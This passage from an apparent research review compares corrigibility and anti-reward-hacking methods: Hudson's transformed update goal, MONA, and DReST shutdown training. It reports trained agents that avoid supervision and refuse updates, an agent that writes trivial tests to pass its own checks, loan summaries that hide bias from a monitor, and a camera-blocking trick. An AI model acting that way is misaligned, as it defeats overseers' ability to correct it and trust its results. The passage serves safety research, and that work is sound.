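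The large bonus seems to have failed for a different reason. At 128, it made shutting down worth far more than reaching the goal, so the best policy for these agents would have been to seek shutdown. But all five versions began with 512 practice episodes in which the agent always refused, followed by only 1,024 episodes of ordinary training. The agents apparently received the large bonus too rarely to overcome this start. The experiment therefore shows both that agents learned the transformed goal quickly and that its incentives were correct.

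In the second experiment, agents earned 1 for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update signal 90% of the time. If the agent accepted the update, a different policy took over, which picked ripe fruit and avoided unripe fruit. Hudson trained each version with 32 seeds and tested it in 1,024 random maps at each of three fruit densities. The table shows the percentage of maps in which agents accepted an update:

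| Version | Fruit on 60% of squares | On 40% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |
| Bonus of 64 for an update | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Unable to refuse | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Bonus of 1 for an update | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| No modification | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. On the densest maps they picked 0.33 supervised fruits on average, compared with 7.8 for the unmodified agents, and their harvest of ripe fruit fell from 8.1 to 5.4. Where fruit was plentiful, the large bonus worked almost as well as the transformation. But agents trained with the bonus often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, as one would expect if updates themselves are rewarding.

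Hudson also found that language models were much less likely to turn off a monitor when their prompts described the transformed goal, but this test involved no training.

### Objections to the transformation

One objection is that the argument about beliefs assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Under that theory, distorting the estimator raises only the next step's reward, not the present one's. But an agent could regard its choice as settling what it does at every step, including the previous one. It might then favor a policy of distorting its beliefs, because the distortion at each previous step would raise its reward at the present one.

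Critics add that language models can already follow non-causal decision theories, and that reinforcement learning selects whole policies rather than individual choices. Hudson expects training to favor causal reasoning by default and would train for it explicitly if it didn't, but doubts that the explicit training would be robust. It seems safest to treat causal reasoning as a requirement of the design, along with the reward.

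The agent also has to learn what happens after it refuses an update, which is difficult. If designers had to let it refuse updates throughout a long training run, they could do so safely only in a simulation. Hudson answers that most steps have no update signal, and on those steps accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes. The agent can therefore learn most of Q from steps on which it was willing to accept. A pretrained model would also already know much of what it needs.

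Some real refusals are still necessary, or the forecast would stop reflecting what refusing actually does. Designers could let refusals happen at random and repeat any important update. If each signal had an independent 5% chance of being refused, an update sent three times would be refused every time in about one of 8,000 cases.

The transformation also has to fit current training methods, which usually adjust action probabilities directly instead of picking the action with the highest Q. Hudson's algorithm adds a second output to the network, called a critic, that estimates Q. The algorithm samples several actions, averages their rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and makes the above-average actions more likely. If the robot refuses with probability 0.8 for a reward of 8 and accepts with probability 0.2 for a reward of 9, the average is 8.2, so training makes accepting more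 likely and refusing less likely.

The remaining objection is that a corrigible agent might build a successor that isn't corrigible. Hudson extends the free refusal to cover updates to every agent that the first one creates, directly or indirectly, and adds a penalty for creating agents without the same property. The penalty must exceed anything the agent could gain by creating such an agent. Applying it requires a list of the actions that create new agents, and nobody has a complete definition of what counts as creating one. A larger penalty also gives the agent a stronger incentive to get around it on a technicality. Hudson thinks an overly broad definition would reduce performance only slightly, which is plausible for a robot that sorts parcels but less so for a system that routinely delegates work to copies of itself.

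### Long-run judgments from an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for a different problem, reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers don't want. With γ = 0, their agent chooses each action to maximize the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An agent trained this way gains nothing from an action that sets up a trick to raise its reward at a later step, unless the overseer considers that action good.

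If the approval scores equal the true long-run values of the best policy, the one-step agent provably acts optimally, because it maximizes immediate reward plus the value of what follows, the same quantity that is maximized in the Bellman equation. If the scores instead come from the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in the first two:

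- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests of high quality.
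- In a loan task, a model summarized an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the correct answer, while income and expenses were right only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which the monitor did not notice. The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.
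- In Camera Dropbox, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original data for neural networks in the last environment. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

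MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until it proved brilliant, so an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacks people could still detect and correct. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate.

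The method also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent could also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. This resembles the loophole in the coin toss, except that it depends on the overseer's beliefs rather than the agent's.

### Errors in the value estimate

Both methods avoid the recursion by relying on a forecast, so their results depend on the forecast's accuracy. Hudson points out that errors in Q never affect the choice between accepting and refusing updates, because both options use the same Q and differ only by δ.

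The robot's choice of action is not protected in this way. Suppose the robot estimates that a refusal might fail, letting the switch to sweeping go ahead. Sorting is then worth less than 8, while unplugging the receiver is still worth 7.5. If the estimated chance of failure is above about 7%, unplugging is worth more and the robot does it. A larger δ would not help, because the robot would receive it for unplugging too. Hudson's remedy is to forecast the value assuming that the refusal succeeds, but the agent still has to learn that forecast from experience.

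Suppose every estimate of Q is within e of the truth. The agent may overrate a bad action by e and underrate the best one by e, so it can lose up to 2e with each choice. Over a long run, the total discounted loss is at most 2e/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor used in the forecast. At γ = 0.95, errors of 0.1 could reduce the agent's return by up to 4, out of a maximum of 20.

Forecasts are hardest to check for actions the agent doesn't take. A critic that learns only from the chosen action could keep misjudging the alternatives, and might even benefit from steering the agent toward predictable outcomes. Hudson proposes having two critics compete in a zero-sum game, which rewards accuracy and gives neither critic a reason to prefer one action over another.

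The experiments with MONA suggest that forecasts can be somewhat inaccurate and still useful. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval scores. The one-step agent then failed at the task more often, but agents that planned a few steps ahead could still do well without blocking the camera. Agents that planned too far ahead learned to block it.

The source of the overseer's forecast also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the actual result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The agent again learned to slip nationality into its summaries, because the copy responded to their tone. If approval came entirely from real outcomes, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. Hudson's transformation protects the channel for updates but not the quality of the original reward. Its critic learns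 Q from real outcomes, so this kind of reward hacking remains.

Heath replaced the exact approval scores in Camera Dropbox with scores from a simple trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails at its task has few chances to exploit it. That run had 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings with only one seed. The result shows that learning a good approval score takes some work, but it doesn't show how well a fully trained one would perform.

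The one-step methods therefore replace at least part of the difficulty of bounding payments with the difficulty of estimating long-run value. This seems preferable, because errors in Q do not make one correction trigger another, and any agent that plans far ahead needs good value estimates anyway. But both methods still depend on an estimator, and an unreliable estimator is the only reason an agent needs second-order corrections.

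### Comparing only runs of equal length

Thornley's approach to shutdown avoids his patience theorem by giving up Completeness, and it uses no compensation. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would sacrifice nothing to prevent a shutdown. C and D are therefore unnecessary, and the designers can make the agent as patient as they like within each length.

Thorstad describes DReST, the reward that Cullen and colleagues used to train their coin-collecting agents in small grid worlds. The reward depends on the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for its chosen run length, and it shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Suppose each repetition halves the reward. Two perfect short runs would earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while one perfect short run and one perfect long run would earn 2. The agent therefore does best by varying the length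 and collecting coins efficiently at each length. This discount applies to repetition, not delay, so it is unrelated to γ.

Hudson objects that such an agent has to decide as if it could not affect how long it will run, which can give great weight to very unlikely events. For example, suppose the warehouse robot always treats a short run and a long run as equally likely. Sorting as usual would earn 10 in a short run and 20 in a long one, for an average of 15. Rebuilding the sorting line would earn nothing in a short run and 50 in a long one, for an average of 25, so the robot prefers to rebuild. But if rebuilding alarmed the operators into shutting the robot down early 99.9% of the time, the robot would actually earn 0.05 on average by rebuilding.

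Hudson argues that this way of deciding can lead either to a large loss of performance or to incorrigible behavior. The grid worlds are a weak test of this objection, because agents there could lengthen a run just by stepping on a button. A harder test would include actions that make some run lengths almost impossible.
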